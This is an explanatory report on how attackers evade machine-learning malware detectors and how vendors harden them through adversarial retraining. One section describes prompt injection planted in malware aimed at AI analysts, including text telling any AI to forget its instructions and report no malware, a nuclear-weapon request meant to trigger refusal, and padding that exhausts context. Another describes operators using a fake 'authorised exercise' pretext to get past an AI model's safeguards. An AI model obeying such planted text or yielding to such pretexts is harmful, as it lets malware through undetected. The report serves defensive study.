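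Criminals have since built test labs of their own. Sophos' *Pointing a Cursor at evading detection* (2026) describes one in which an operator used several AI agents to develop malware and test it against products from Sophos, CrowdStrike and Microsoft. The lab covered more than 70 evasion techniques, and Sophos linked the work to known ransomware and data theft. The operator presented it as an authorised security exercise, probably to get around the AI model's safeguards. Sophos told Help Net Security that it had seen attackers try this kind of pretext several times in the past year (*Sophos uncovers AI-powered malware lab built for EDR evasion*, 2026).

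The agents first reported mostly failures and then, after revisions, almost universal success against the products. Sophos found that the lab's own records do not necessarily support this, and it could not explain the discrepancy. The attempt was therefore serious, but its success is unconfirmed. People reviewed the results and directed each round, so they did more of the work than the agents' reports might suggest. The testing also exposed the lab, because its copy of the Sophos product raised alerts about the malicious files and Sophos's analysts followed them up. Attackers can test privately at little risk only if the vendor doesn't find out, which is difficult to ensure when the product reports back to the vendor.

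Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes a more automated case involving an espionage group whose methods and targets Anthropic considers consistent with the Russian state. The group's AI agents monitored whether security products detected its malware. When one did, the agents kept modifying and rebuilding the malware until nothing detected it. The group then prepared it for use in live operations. Anthropic identified more than 20 target organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe.

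This is close to the black-box search that researchers simulate. Anthropic concludes that capable attackers can now, "at least in theory", get past new detections faster than defenders produce them, but it names no security product, gives no success rate, and doesn't report how long a rebuilt program lasted on victims' machines. Its argument is also mainly about signatures, which a rebuilt file can evade without evading a learned model.

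The same group also used easier methods, much as Apruzzese and colleagues would predict. It stole email from at least eight organisations by tricking people into approving sign-ins, which left no malicious file for an antivirus model to scan. Some of its Windows malware stopped the victim's security updates, which blocked new signatures.

### Text in malware aimed at AI analysts

Security teams increasingly use large language models to judge whether suspicious files are malicious or to explain what their code does. This gives attackers a new way to interfere with detection. The model receives the analyst's question and the file's contents together as text and cannot reliably tell them apart, so a sentence in the file can act as an instruction, such as to report the file as safe. Security researchers call this prompt injection. Attackers can also include text that resembles a request the model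 is trained to decline, which may cause the model to refuse the task without examining the malicious code.

The text does nothing when the program runs, much like the content attackers add to mislead older models. But the attacker only has to write a few sentences, without knowing the model's features or searching for changes that mislead it.

Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (June 2025) described an early example of prompt injection against AI malware analysis. Somebody in the Netherlands had anonymously uploaded a half-finished program to VirusTotal. It contained text that told any AI model to forget its previous instructions and declare that it had found no malware. Check Point gave the code to two OpenAI models, o3 and GPT-4.1, and both ignored the text and continued the analysis. The researchers couldn't tell whether the author had been serious.

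By September 2026 attackers had tried a similar idea in a real operation. ESET's *GuardBreaker* describes a script that UAC-0099, a Russia-aligned group, used early in an attack on a target in Ukraine. The group had inserted a comment asking for help building a nuclear weapon, apparently to make an AI scanner refuse to read further. ESET also mentions several malicious software packages containing text aimed at AI scanners, including one that repeated a phrase tens of thousands of times to use up the amount of text a model can take in. These are all attempts, and ESET doesn't report that the comment stopped any scanner or that the target in Ukraine even used one.

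The best evidence on whether such text works comes from Talos, Cisco's threat research group. Fetterman (2026), in *Ignore all instructions and read this blog*, surveyed 84 samples from four malware families, collected between January 2025 and July 2026. The best techniques steered the AI analysis in the attacker's favour in about 35% of test runs. This shows that such text can work in tests, though less effective techniques would presumably score lower. Fetterman also found that malware authors copy one another. Over 15 months, the same misleading comment turned up word for word in nine other scripts from at least four separate actors. Copying takes almost no effort, so the technique can spread even if it seldom works.

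Fetterman recommends keeping AI models in the analysis and building the system to treat text inside a sample as evidence, never as an instruction. This implies that when a model refuses to analyze a file, the system should record the analysis as unfinished rather than the file as clean, and pass the file to a sandbox, another detector or a human analyst. If the system released every file that received no verdict, an attacker could get malware through by triggering a refusal, even though the model had behaved as its developers intended.

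The text that caused the refusal can also help with detection. Fetterman points out that the model has to be able to read it, so a scanner can find it too. But a security tutorial or a test file could contain the same words, so a product that blocked every file containing them would raise false alarms. It seems safer to treat the text as a reason for closer inspection.

### How large the threat appears to be

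AI-assisted evasion still seems to be a small part of what defenders face, judging by counts from customers' machines. Sophos' *Fake AI, real malware* reviews the company's casework for the year to the end of June 2026 and confirms 38 cases that involved AI. In 35 of them, attackers abused AI products or brands, mostly by offering fake installers for popular AI tools. In the other three, they used AI to build or test their own tools, and one of those cases was the test lab. Sophos found no confirmed case of an AI agent running an attack with minimal human involvement.

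Another of the three shows how an attacker can avoid the detector. The attacker wrote a remote-control program with an AI coding agent, but got into the victim's network through a web application on a machine that Sophos was not monitoring. When the attacker moved to protected machines, Sophos's behavioural detection flagged the program as soon as it arrived.

Unit 42's *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026) gives an even lower count. Unit 42, the research group of the security vendor Palo Alto Networks, collected 405 malware samples connected to AI, then looked for them on its customers' machines. Only 12 had appeared there, and the company's product raised alerts for all of them. Most of the 12 were versions of a single ransomware family, which researchers believe its developers wrote partly with AI. Much of the rest of the collection was demonstrations, security tests and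 ordinary malware with an AI company's name on it.

Unit 42's data support a narrower conclusion than its claim that the AI component "does not evade detection". The 405 samples were all files that somebody had already identified, so they could not include malware that nobody had noticed. The data from customers' machines end in June 2025, before the 2026 cases from Sophos and Anthropic. One of the 12 also got past static detection at first, because it carried a digital signature that made it look legitimate. It reached more than 50 organisations before behavioural analysis and a cloud sandbox identified it as malware, though according to Unit 42 it never ran successfully on a protected machine.

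The security company Arctic Wolf collected 22,331 files with signs of AI involvement from malware repositories between February 2025 and February 2026. It reports that 39% had no detections from signature-based antivirus products at the time. Arctic Wolf sells a product that uses machine learning instead of signatures, so it has a commercial interest in this comparison. The figure doesn't measure how well learned models perform, and some of the files were too badly written to run, so missing them did no harm. Arctic Wolf could link only 1.4% of the files to known targeted attacks or established groups. The two companies' findings are compatible, even though Arctic Wolf's looks much worse, because a repository can hold a lot of new malware that signatures miss and few customers ever encounter.

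Interest among criminals is high. Anthropic banned 832 accounts for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, and 67.3% of them had used AI to write malware, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026). These figures cover only attempts, and only by people Anthropic caught.

AI-assisted evasion seems to be a real but so far limited threat. Attackers test malware against security products and revise it when they detect it, and AI has made this easier. None of these cases shows a criminal deliberately exploiting what a model had learned in training, the way Skylight's researchers did with Cylance. Most attackers probably still find it easier to use a stolen password or attack an unprotected machine than to evade a detector.

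The evidence cannot show how often evasion succeeds, because a successful evasion raises no alert and vendors can count only those they later discover. Some malware that every product initially misses is detected later, as the malware in EMBER2024's challenge set was. A vendor can check its own product for misses by rescanning old files with each new version of the detector. The number of malicious files that earlier versions passed is a minimum count of what the product missed, but it does not show how many of those misses resulted from deliberate evasion.

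## Retraining a commercial antivirus model on adversarial malware

In adversarial training, a developer adds altered malware that got past a model to the training data with its correct label, then trains the model again. Researchers developed the method for image classifiers, and Tsingenopoulos and colleagues regard it as almost the only defence against evasion that later attacks have not broken. In a 2024 study, they tested it on a model design from a commercial antivirus product, using a method they named AutoRobust. The attack success rate fell from 74% to zero, or to slightly above zero when the attacker was allowed to alter the malware more, and the model did not lose accuracy on ordinary files.

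### The two loops of adversarial training

Adversarial training looks for the model parameters θ that solve this problem:

min over θ of E [ max over x′ in Δ(x) of L(f(x′; θ), y) ]

Here x is a training file as the model sees it, y is its correct label, and Δ(x) is the set of altered versions an attacker could make from it. The model's output for an altered version x′ is f(x′; θ). L is the loss, which grows as the output moves away from the correct label, and E is the average over the training data.

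The inner loop (the "max") attacks the model by searching Δ(x), for each file x, for the version with the highest loss. For malware, this is the version the model scores as least malicious. Suppose the loss is the negative natural logarithm of the maliciousness score, a common choice. If the best alteration lowers a malicious file's score from 0.95 out of 1 to 0.20, the loss rises from 0.05 to 1.61. The outer loop (the "min") is ordinary training on these altered versions, which adjusts θ to lower the average loss. The attack then starts again on the changed model, which may have new weaknesses.

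Δ(x) is usually far too large to search completely, so the inner loop finds a bad case, but not necessarily the worst one. The model learns nothing about the cases the search missed.

For images, Δ(x) normally contains every picture within a small distance of the original. The standard search method is projected gradient descent, which repeatedly takes a small step in the direction that raises the loss and moves the result back into Δ(x) whenever it falls outside. *REPLICANT* (McFadden, Tsingenopoulos et al., 2026) uses the same formula for malware, but its Δ(x) contains changes that leave the program working. Projected gradient descent no longer fits because its steps don't account for the gap between feature space and problem space.

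### The vendor's model and the test files

The model in the AutoRobust study reads reports from CAPEv2, an open-source sandbox that records a program's behaviour as structured text. These reports vary greatly in size. Bošanský, Kouba and colleagues (2022), in *Avast-CTU Public CAPE Dataset*, published almost 49,000 of them, a few over 800 MB. The model uses hierarchical multi-instance learning, an architecture that accepts such reports without hand-designed features. Roughly, small neural networks turn each entry into numbers, the model pools the numbers within each list of entries (for example by taking their average and maximum), and further layers combine the pooled numbers into a score.

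Tsingenopoulos and colleagues obtained the model from an industrial partner they don't name, and they describe the model as a component of a widely known commercial antivirus. One of the researchers worked at Gen Digital, which owns Avast.

The researchers trained this model on reports they generated by running 26,200 Windows programs in a sandbox. The 8,600 harmless programs came from Chocolatey, a volunteer-maintained collection of software packages. The 17,600 malicious ones came from VirusTotal and belonged to just three families. The researchers kept the sandbox off the internet for safety, so they chose families that would still do something malicious without a connection. Each program ran for 150 seconds on a virtual machine disguised as an ordinary office computer.

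The model received only the summary of each report, which has 13 categories. They cover the files and registry keys that the program used, the commands it ran, the operating-system functions it looked up, the services it created or started, and its mutexes. The registry is where Windows keeps its settings, and mutexes are named locks that programs use to coordinate their work. Each category lists an entry only once, and the order of entries has no meaning. An average report had about 1,000 entries.

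### Which changes the attack could make

To fill Δ(x), Tsingenopoulos and colleagues asked what an attacker could do to a finished program without breaking it:

- The attack could add entries in every category, because a program can do extra things without giving up its original function.
- It could replace entries in every category except operating-system functions, where a substitution might stop the program from working.
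- It could not remove entries at all, because that would generally mean rewriting the source code.

Some entries in the report depend on others. If a program writes a file and later runs it, both actions have to use the same name. So when the attack renamed a file in one place, the researchers' software changed every other mention of it.

These rules still allow a practically unlimited number of altered reports. The researchers searched them with a reinforcement-learning agent, the same general kind of attack program that Kozák and colleagues used against commercial engines. At each step the agent chose a type of change, a category to change and a source for the new text, such as a dictionary or the entries typical of harmless programs. It could also use an explanation tool to target the entries that mattered most. The tool finds the smallest part of a report that the model scores nearly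 the same as the whole.

In this white-box attack, the agent saw the 32 numbers into which the model had condensed the report, and it earned a reward when the malice score fell. An attack succeeded if it lowered the score to 0.5 or less within 1,000 changes, or within 2,000 in a second set of tests. Even 1,000 changes were enough to double the length of an average report.

### Fifteen rounds of attack and retraining

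In each round, an agent attacked the current model many times. The researchers then added the altered reports to the training data with their true labels and trained the model for one pass on a mixture of altered and original reports. They repeated this 15 times.

Every round began with an untrained agent. Agents from earlier rounds often failed against the retrained model, but a new one could learn another way to evade it. The researchers therefore didn't trust the model's accuracy on reports altered by an agent it had already trained against. For the final test, they trained another new agent more extensively and attacked only reports that the model had classified correctly and that neither the model nor the agent had seen before.

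The table gives the results of that final test. Clean accuracy is accuracy on ordinary files that nobody has altered to deceive the model.

| Task | Retraining | Attack success, 1,000 changes | Attack success, 2,000 changes | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malware or harmless | None | 73.8% | 80.2% | 99.0% |
| Malware or harmless | Gradient-based | 72.2% | 71.8% | 99.1% |
| Malware or harmless | AutoRobust | 0.0% | 1.6% | 99.1% |
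| Malware family | None | 100% | 99.8% | 98.8% |
| Malware family | Gradient-based | 99.5% | 99.8% | 98.8% |
| Malware family | AutoRobust | 0.0% | 0.5% | 98.8% |

The original model was very easy to evade, often with as few as ten changes. After the model was retrained with AutoRobust, the agent never evaded it at the smaller limit on changes. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues write that the final success rate was always zero, but they report rates of 1.6% and 0.5% for 2,000 changes.

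In the family task, an attack succeeded if the model no longer assigned the program to its true family, even if the program still counted as malware. These figures therefore matter less to a customer than to an analyst who needs to know what has infected a machine.

Before retraining, malware that the agent had attacked ended with an average malice score of 0.31 with a budget of 1,000 changes and 0.23 with a budget of 2,000. After retraining, the averages were 1.00 and 0.98. A real product would probably need a threshold well above 0.5, but raising it would have let little of this malware past the retrained model, at least at the 1,000-change budget.

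Adversarial training did not reduce accuracy on ordinary files here, although it often does. The researchers suggest that 15 extra rounds of training acted as regularisation, which discourages a model from fitting chance patterns in its training data. The family model, however, lost some accuracy on ordinary reports during the process, partly because it forgot them while learning altered ones. Adjusting the mixture of ordinary and altered reports largely solved this.

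Retraining also changed what the model relied on. Before retraining, the explanation tool disproportionately identified files as important, although an attacker can change their names freely. After retraining, the share of files fell, while registry keys and operating-system functions remained important. In the retrained family model, functions became the most important category. They were the only entries the agent could not replace, so the model apparently relied more on evidence that the attacker had to leave in place. This is good evidence that the model did more than memorise altered reports. However, the repair depends on the researchers' rule against replacing functions, and an attacker who can change them may be able to evade the retrained model.

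### Why gradient-based training failed

Gradient-based training barely helped, even though it is the standard method for images. The comparison somewhat favoured AutoRobust, because the final test used the kind of agent that AutoRobust had trained against. But a separate study of Windows malware found the same failure and measured its causes.

In *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022) retrained a random forest, a model made of many decision trees, on altered versions of 1,500 malicious files. The model used static features. One set of altered files came from AIMED, a tool that changes real programs and checks in a sandbox that they still run. Another came from projected gradient descent, which changed only the feature values. The original model detected 76.25% of AIMED's altered malware.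 Retraining on the gradient examples raised this to 76.83%, and retraining on AIMED's examples raised it to 95.24%. Using four times as many gradient examples made no noticeable difference.

AIMED and the gradient method moved files in different directions. Dyrmishi and colleagues found an average cosine similarity of 0.39 between the changes, where 1 means that two changes point the same way in feature space and 0 means that they are at right angles. AIMED also moved files much farther. It moved a file about 42 times the distance between the original and the nearest harmless file, while the gradient method covered only 2% of that distance. The forest had learned to withstand tiny changes in directions that real alterations seldom take.

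A random forest has no gradient, so the researchers had to compute the gradient-based examples on a substitute neural network. Using a substitute may explain part of the failure, but probably not most of it. They also tried a gradient-free search that follows some of the file format's rules, and retraining on its examples left the forest slightly worse, at 75.75%.

Gradient-based training can work outside malware files. In the same study, Dyrmishi and colleagues used it on models that detect traffic from botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers, and the retrained models stopped every realistic attack in the test. The gradient-based and realistic examples pointed in nearly the same direction, with similarities between 0.88 and 0.97, and, where the researchers checked, both relied heavily on the same feature. Gradient examples are therefore worth trying where they resemble what an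 attacker can do. They probably don't for sandbox reports, because an attacker can add hundreds of entries, while gradient examples only slightly shift the numbers for existing ones.

### Editing reports instead of programs

AutoRobust edited the reports directly and never built the altered programs, because running them would have taken too long. The agent made between 50,000 and 200,000 changes in each of the 15 rounds. At 150 seconds per sandbox run, running a new program for each change would have taken between 31,250 and 125,000 hours. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues estimate an average of about seven years on their equipment, compared with the 45 hours it took to edit the reports.

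The obstacle is smaller for a large vendor, which could do seven years of runs in under four weeks with a hundred sandboxes in parallel, although it would have to repeat the work at every major retraining. A vendor could also test several changes per run, but the agent would then get less precise feedback.

Retraining can also make raw-byte models harder to evade, but it can take a lot of processor time. Lucas, Pai and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training for Raw-Binary Malware Classifiers*, retrained such models on altered programs. In the best case, this cut one attack's success rate from 90% to 5%, according to the project report, CPS-VO's *Securing Safety-Critical Machine Learning Algorithms* (2023). But each altered program took between 5 and 4,424 seconds to make. A follow-up paper, *Training Robust ML-based Raw-Binary Malware Detectors in Hours, not Months* (Lucas, Lin and colleagues,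 2024), estimates that this approach needs between 12 and 463 days of processor time per model, and about 174 days for the best one. Testing the finished model takes up to 35 more days.

The follow-up's method changes selected bytes in whatever way most misleads the model, without checking whether the file still runs, which it usually won't. On average, this used 91% less computation than the earlier methods, and the resulting models were both more robust and more accurate on ordinary files. The strongest attack, which had succeeded up to 100% of the time, succeeded less than 20% of the time against the best of the new models.

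This seems to conflict with Dyrmishi and colleagues, who found unrealistic examples useless against malware. The results may differ because the newer method was designed to imitate the pattern of changes that real attacks make. AutoRobust did something comparable, using altered reports that no program had produced. Training examples apparently don't have to be working malware, as long as they change the model's input as working malware would.

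Tsingenopoulos and colleagues see an advantage for defenders, who can train on edited reports while attackers have to build programs that work. The advantage is real only if the edited reports match what altered programs would produce, and the researchers did little to check this. They modified the sandbox's monitoring software so that it made the same kinds of changes while programs ran, then manually inspected a few of the results. This showed that the changes are possible and can stay consistent across a report, but the researchers didn't test malware that makes the changes itself.

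Programs also don't behave identically every time they run. In *Tarallo*, Digregorio, Maccarrone and colleagues (2024) point out that changes computed for one recorded run may not work in the next. Their attack accounts for this and evaded two detectors based on behaviour sequences up to 99% of the time. AutoRobust's unordered summaries should vary less than sequences do, but one program can still produce several reports, and a model that resists changes to one report may not resist the same changes to another.

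### What the theorem proves

Tsingenopoulos and colleagues also present a theorem as a way to guarantee a level of robustness. The attacker can make a defined set of changes and earns a reward of 1 for evading the model within a time limit and 0 for failing. A policy is the attacker's rule for choosing the next change. The theorem states that a model is robust to this attacker with probability p if and only if the best possible policy has an expected reward of 1 − p.

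The proof is short. The average of a series of ones and zeros is the share of ones, so

expected reward = 1 × P(evasion) + 0 × P(no evasion) = P(evasion) = 1 − p.

This is correct, but it is hardly more than a definition of p. It describes what a perfect attacker's success rate would mean but doesn't help anyone find that attacker.

The experiment measured the success rate of one trained agent, which was 1.6% at 2,000 changes. If that agent were the best possible attacker, p would be 0.984. A better attacker could succeed more often, so the result shows only that p is at most 0.984, apart from sampling error. A customer who wants a guarantee needs a lower bound on p, which no number of failed attacks can establish. The sampling error depends on the number of test files. With 300 reports, for example, zero successes would still be compatible with a true success rate of about 1%.

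There are two reasons to doubt that the agent was the best possible. It trained for a different reward from the one in the theorem, earning credit for lowering the score and sometimes losing credit for using many steps. It also chose only where new text should come from, not the exact text. The researchers wanted to control individual characters, but this would have taken too much computation. An attacker who followed the same rules but chose every name deliberately might find evasions that the agent could not.

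Later work by McFadden and colleagues gives a more direct reason to be cautious about a measured evasion rate of zero. They ran a similar 15-round process on Android detectors. The agents found almost no new evasions after five rounds if each had the same amount of training, but they kept finding them until the end when the researchers doubled the training every five rounds. An agent can therefore fail because it had too little training. The Android result doesn't prove that this happened in the AutoRobust study, where the final agent did train for longer than the others.

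A robustness certificate proves that no permitted change to a given file can alter the model's verdict. AutoRobust has strong test results but does not provide this proof.

### How far the results apply to a real product

The vendor supplied the model's design, but the researchers trained it on their own data. The 74% success rate therefore doesn't measure how often malware could evade the vendor's product, which would use a model trained on the vendor's data alongside other layers of detection. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues also do not report that the vendor released a model hardened in this way.

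The collection was also an easy one, because a model that has to recognise only three malware families can rely on a few traits specific to them, and those traits may be easy to defend. The choice of test files can also inflate a model's accuracy. Bošanský and colleagues trained a model to name malware families from the static part of sandbox reports. Its accuracy was well above 95% when they split training and test files at random, but fell to about 63% when they trained it on older files and tested it on newer ones. A model that also used the programs' behaviour reached 94.5% on the newer files. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues report no split by date, so their clean accuracy of 99% may not last long in use.

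Accuracy also doesn't show whether the model meets the false positive rate a product needs, which Bošanský and colleagues put at about one in 10,000. An accuracy of 99.1% means nine errors in 1,000 files, and the AutoRobust results don't separate false alarms from missed malware. Retraining on malicious reports full of entries from harmless programs might make a model flag more harmless programs. The overall accuracy rules out a large increase in false alarms, but it wouldn't reveal a rise from one in 10,000 to ten in 10,000, which would make the product unusable.

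Running the malware offline narrowed the test further. Some programs may have shown only part of their behaviour, and the 13 categories include no network activity. Bošanský and colleagues, by contrast, gave their malware an internet connection.

The most important restriction is probably the rule against removing entries. Malware authors can remove entries by rewriting their own source code, and an attacker may not even need the source code. Malware that detects a sandbox and stays inactive produces a report without most of its malicious entries, and AutoRobust's agent never used a similar tactic. The researchers tried to prevent this by disguising their virtual machines, which is a sensible defence but separate from retraining the model.

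### The closest thing to a repeat

No published study appears to have repeated the AutoRobust experiment on the vendor's model or on another model that takes sandbox reports as input. The closest is a 2026 study by McFadden and colleagues, a group that includes several of the AutoRobust researchers. They applied the 15-round method to seven Android detectors that use static features.

Their test was harder in some respects. They used 224,965 apps from 2021 to 2024, about 10% of them malicious, and tested the detectors on malware that appeared in the two years after the training data. The agent could only add code taken from harmless apps. Against the original detectors, the white-box agent succeeded almost every time. After retraining, a new agent of the same kind succeeded with 9.9% of the malware on average, ranging from 1.9% for a random forest to 18.2% for a neural network. A different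 attack succeeded with 16.3%, and the agent's success rate was far higher when it could use changes left out of the training.

Retraining also made the models worse at classifying ordinary apps on average, which the AutoRobust study didn't find. McFadden and colleagues measured this with the F1 score, which combines missed malware and false alarms and has a maximum of 100. Retraining lowered the average score in the first month after training from 80.4 to 74.8. The effect varied widely between models. A linear model that its designers had already built to resist evasion dropped from 78.7 to 60.8, while one neural network improved slightly.

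The AutoRobust study's main finding, that retraining on realistic changes greatly reduces the success of attacks that use those changes, therefore holds in a different setting. Its zero success rate for attacks and its improvement in accuracy with no downside did not carry over. A vendor planning this repair should expect some attacks to keep working, and should measure the effect on its own harmless files before relying on the figures from three malware families.

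## Whether retrained models resist attacks they have not seen

Adversarial training lowers a model's error on the altered files that the training attack finds. It doesn't train the model on other altered files, so the protection may not extend much beyond that attack. Suppose an attack tool disguises malware by adding text from harmless programs. A retrained model could learn to give such text less weight, which would help against any attack that adds text. It could instead learn to recognise some trace that the tool leaves in every file, which would help only against that tool. A test with the same tool couldn't show which of these the model had learned.

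A model trained on many altered copies of a few programs might also memorise those programs by learning to recognise the parts that the attack never changes. Lucas and colleagues raised this risk in their 2023 study of raw-byte models, and reduced it by preparing about 126,000 files for alteration, compared with 200 in earlier work.

### Three attacks on a raw-byte model

Lucas and colleagues attacked MalConv, the raw-byte network, in three ways. One replaces instructions in the program's code with equivalent ones, another moves blocks of code and fills the gaps with instructions that do nothing, and the third appends content to the file. Their 2024 follow-up compares models trained against each attack. The table gives attack success rates for 100 malicious files, with additions limited to 5% of the file's size. The last column gives the detection rate for unaltered malware at a false positive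 rate of 0.1%.

| Changes used in training | Replaced instructions | Moved code | Appended content | Unaltered malware detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26% | 99% | 95% | 96% |
| Replaced instructions | 7% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| Moved code | 13% | 11% | 71% | 93% |
| Appended content | 19% | 80% | 50% | 87% |
| All three | 13% | 21% | 33% | 91% |
| Blocks of misleading bytes | 10% | 16% | 17% | 96% |

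Retraining a model with replaced instructions as the only attack reduced that attack's success rate from 26% to 7%, but the retrained model missed 94% of the files with appended content. A vendor that tested only with replaced instructions could report the improvement without detecting this weakness.

Training a model on one attack can give it some protection against others. Training on attacks that move code halved the success of attacks that replace instructions. It also gave modest protection against attacks that append content, probably because attacks that move code and attacks that append content both insert blocks of bytes chosen to mislead the model. Training on all three attacks gave broader protection but lowered the detection rate for ordinary malware.

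The last row shows the faster method from the previous section, which doesn't produce working programs. It gave the best overall result, but 17% is probably optimistic. The researchers picked this model from 375 candidates using the same 100 files they used for the published figures. They had also designed the method to imitate the moved-code and appended-content attacks, so these were not entirely new to the model. Finally, the table lists each attack separately, but an attacker who could try all three on every file would succeed with at least 17% of them, and perhaps as many as 43% if the attacks worked on different files.

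### A harder test

The weakest test of a retrained model reuses altered files that an attacker made to fool the old one. Running the attack again on the retrained model is a better test. If the attack program learns from experience, the tester should also train a new one from scratch, as in the AutoRobust study. But even a new attack program can't reveal a weakness to changes it isn't allowed to make.

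Researchers still publish tests that reuse the training attack. *Phantomware* (2026), which proposes another way to retrain raw-byte models, criticises the detector EXE-scanner for this. EXE-scanner's developers trained it only on adversarial malware and tested it with the same attacks that had produced the training files, so its performance against other attacks is unknown. *Phantomware* tests its own model with transfer attacks, which its developers prepared on other models. This avoids reusing the training attack, but a transfer attack is usually weaker than one aimed directly at the model.

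A better test adds kinds of change that the training left out. In 2023, Lucas and colleagues took the model they had trained on all three attacks and tested it on other changes, such as renaming and adding sections. It detected 49% of the altered files on average, compared with 23% for the original model. Retraining therefore helped against unfamiliar changes, but about half the files still got through. Some of these changes occasionally break a program, so the share of working malware that got through may have been smaller.

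The tester also needs to raise the perturbation budget. A model trained on files that had grown by up to 1% resisted moved-code attacks that added up to 5% about as well as models trained on the larger additions. But in the 2024 follow-up, the model trained on appended content missed 19% of files at a 1% budget and 50% at a 5% budget. In the 2023 study, the appending attack succeeded more often after training on larger additions, and the detection rate for ordinary malware fell from 96% to 17%.

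Even 5% is a small budget for malware, since an attacker can double a file's size without making it less useful. A tester should therefore report results at several budgets, including some well above those used in training.

### What determines how far protection extends

Bostani, Pierazzi and colleagues (2024), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training on Malware Classifiers*, studied which choices make adversarial training work for Android malware. They list ten factors:

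- the amount of training data and its distribution;
- the number, sparsity and type of features;
- the flexibility of the model;
- how confidently the model misjudges the altered examples;
- how many changes each example may contain;
- the share of the training malware that is altered;
- whether the examples correspond to apps that could exist.

The researchers used three types of model and two collections of apps from 2012 to 2018, one of about 150,000 apps and the other of about 323,000. For part of the study, they trained each neural network on one of two realistic attacks, then tested it against both. One attack was white-box, and the other could only query the model. The table shows the share of altered malware that the networks detected, after a correction explained below.

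| Features in the model | Attack used in training | White-box attack: detected | Black-box attack: detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000, mostly zero | White-box | 63.6% | 0.5% |
| 10,000, mostly zero | Black-box | 0.0% | 17.7% |
| 379, dense | White-box | 71.0% | 31.6% |
| 379, dense | Black-box | 94.3% | 85.5% |

Training on one attack gave essentially no protection against the other when the model used 10,000 features. With 379 features, it gave partial protection in one case and strong protection in the other. The rows are only roughly comparable because the limit on changes varied from 50 to 90 features. Bostani and colleagues found that protection carried over when the training attack often changed the same features as the new attack. Such overlap is more likely with a small feature set, where even a blind search soon reaches most of the vulnerable features.

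Training on unrealistic examples sometimes gave broader protection. When the researchers trained the 10,000-feature network on an attack that altered feature values without producing a real app, it detected 59.3% of malware altered by the white-box attack and 48.6% altered by the black-box attack. Unrealistic examples harmed a linear model more, because it is less able to adapt to them. In the worst case, with 379 features, they lowered its F1 score on ordinary apps from 71.3 to 51.0, while training on realistic examples left it at 71.2. The researchers attribute the harm to unrealistic examples blurring the boundary between malware and harmless apps at combinations of feature values that no real malware could have.

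#### Flaws in earlier evaluations

Bostani and colleagues also identify five common flaws in tests of retrained models. One is to credit retraining for failures caused by the limit on the attack. Suppose a retrained model detects 70% of altered malware when the attacker can make 50 changes. The original model detects 30% under the same limit and 10% with no limit. The limit therefore accounts for 20 percentage points, and the researchers subtract them:

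70% − (30% − 10%) = 50%.

The table above uses this correction, which still includes the 10% that the original model detected without a limit. Comparing the two models under the same limit gives an improvement of 40 points, which is a simpler measure of what retraining achieved.

Another flaw is testing against only one kind of attacker. White-box attacks aren't always the strongest, and in this study the black-box attack sometimes did better. Researchers also often test only one set of features, or use attacks that can't produce working malware.

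The remaining flaw is ignoring chance differences between training runs. The researchers recommend fixing the random numbers used in training, which makes a result repeatable. Repeating the training with several different sets would also show how much the result depends on chance. Chance could matter a great deal, because small changes in the settings had large effects. One decision tree detected 58.1% of altered malware after training with a limit of 50 changes, 18.8% with a limit of 55 and 49.2% with a limit of 60.

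### Cheap examples in three fields

Dyrmishi and colleagues needed about 45 seconds to make each realistic example, an altered malware file that still worked, but only 0.002 seconds to make an unrealistic one by altering the feature values directly. They therefore tested whether training on unrealistic examples could protect models against realistic attacks in three fields. As the previous section reported, this training hardly helped malware detectors but fully protected models that detect botnet traffic.

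The botnet result is most convincing for one of the three data sets. The original model for that data set was good at recognising ordinary botnet traffic but detected none of the altered traffic, and the retrained model detected all of the altered traffic. The original models for the other two data sets already detected 71% and 85% of the altered traffic. They were also much worse than the first model at telling ordinary botnet traffic from normal traffic, and one of them was not far above chance.

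The third field was text classification, where the attack that took little compute misspelled words and the realistic one replaced them with synonyms. On a collection of tweets labelled as offensive or not, the original model correctly classified 11.6% of the texts altered with synonyms. Training on misspellings raised this to 19.2%, and training on synonyms raised it to 43.2%. Training for four times as long on misspellings still left the model less accurate on these texts than training on synonyms did.

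The model trained on synonyms also resisted a second synonym attack that its training hadn't included. It classified 45.0% of those texts correctly, compared with 18.5% for the original model. Protection can therefore extend to a new attack that makes the same kind of change.

The malware experiment used only one realistic attack tool, AIMED, both to make the realistic training examples and to test the retrained model. The 95.24% detection rate after this training is good evidence that realistic examples work better than unrealistic ones against AIMED, but it may overstate the protection against other attacks.

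### Repeated rounds of attack and defence

An attacker can adapt to a retrained model, so one round of retraining may not be enough. *Adversarial Co-Evolution of Malware and Detection Models* (Jurečková, Jureček and colleagues, 2026) treats the contest between attacker and detector as a two-level optimisation problem, with the same inner and outer loops as ordinary adversarial training.

The researchers approximated a solution in rounds. They trained a random forest on static features, then used MAB-Malware, the attack tool from the earlier product tests, to alter the training malware until it evaded the model. They added the successful files to the training data, along with those from all earlier rounds, then retrained the model and attacked it again. They stopped when the tool found no new evasions.

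They did this separately for three malware families and compared the result with that of a single round of retraining. The table gives the attack success rate on files kept out of training.

| Malware family | Original model | One round | Repeated rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mokes | 95.83% | 6.25% | 0% |
| Strab | 77.36% | 45.28% | 1.89% |
| DCRat | 96.00% | 90.00% | 0% |

Repeated rounds clearly helped against this tool, especially for DCRat. The tool evaded the model with all 155 DCRat training files in three successive rounds, then with none. For Strab, the number of new evasions went from 128 to 118, then 25, 99 and finally 1. A defender who stopped after the third round might have wrongly concluded that the attack had almost stopped working.

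Jurečková and colleagues used only 500 files per family, half of them harmless, and the percentages imply about 50 malicious test files in each case. If none of 50 attempts succeeds, the true success rate could still be about 6%. The 1.89% appears to be one file in 53. The researchers report that evading the final Strab model took an average of 3,118 queries, up from 31, but this average seems to come from that one file. Accuracy on unaltered files stayed the same or improved, but there were too few harmless files to show whether the false positive rate is low enough for a product.

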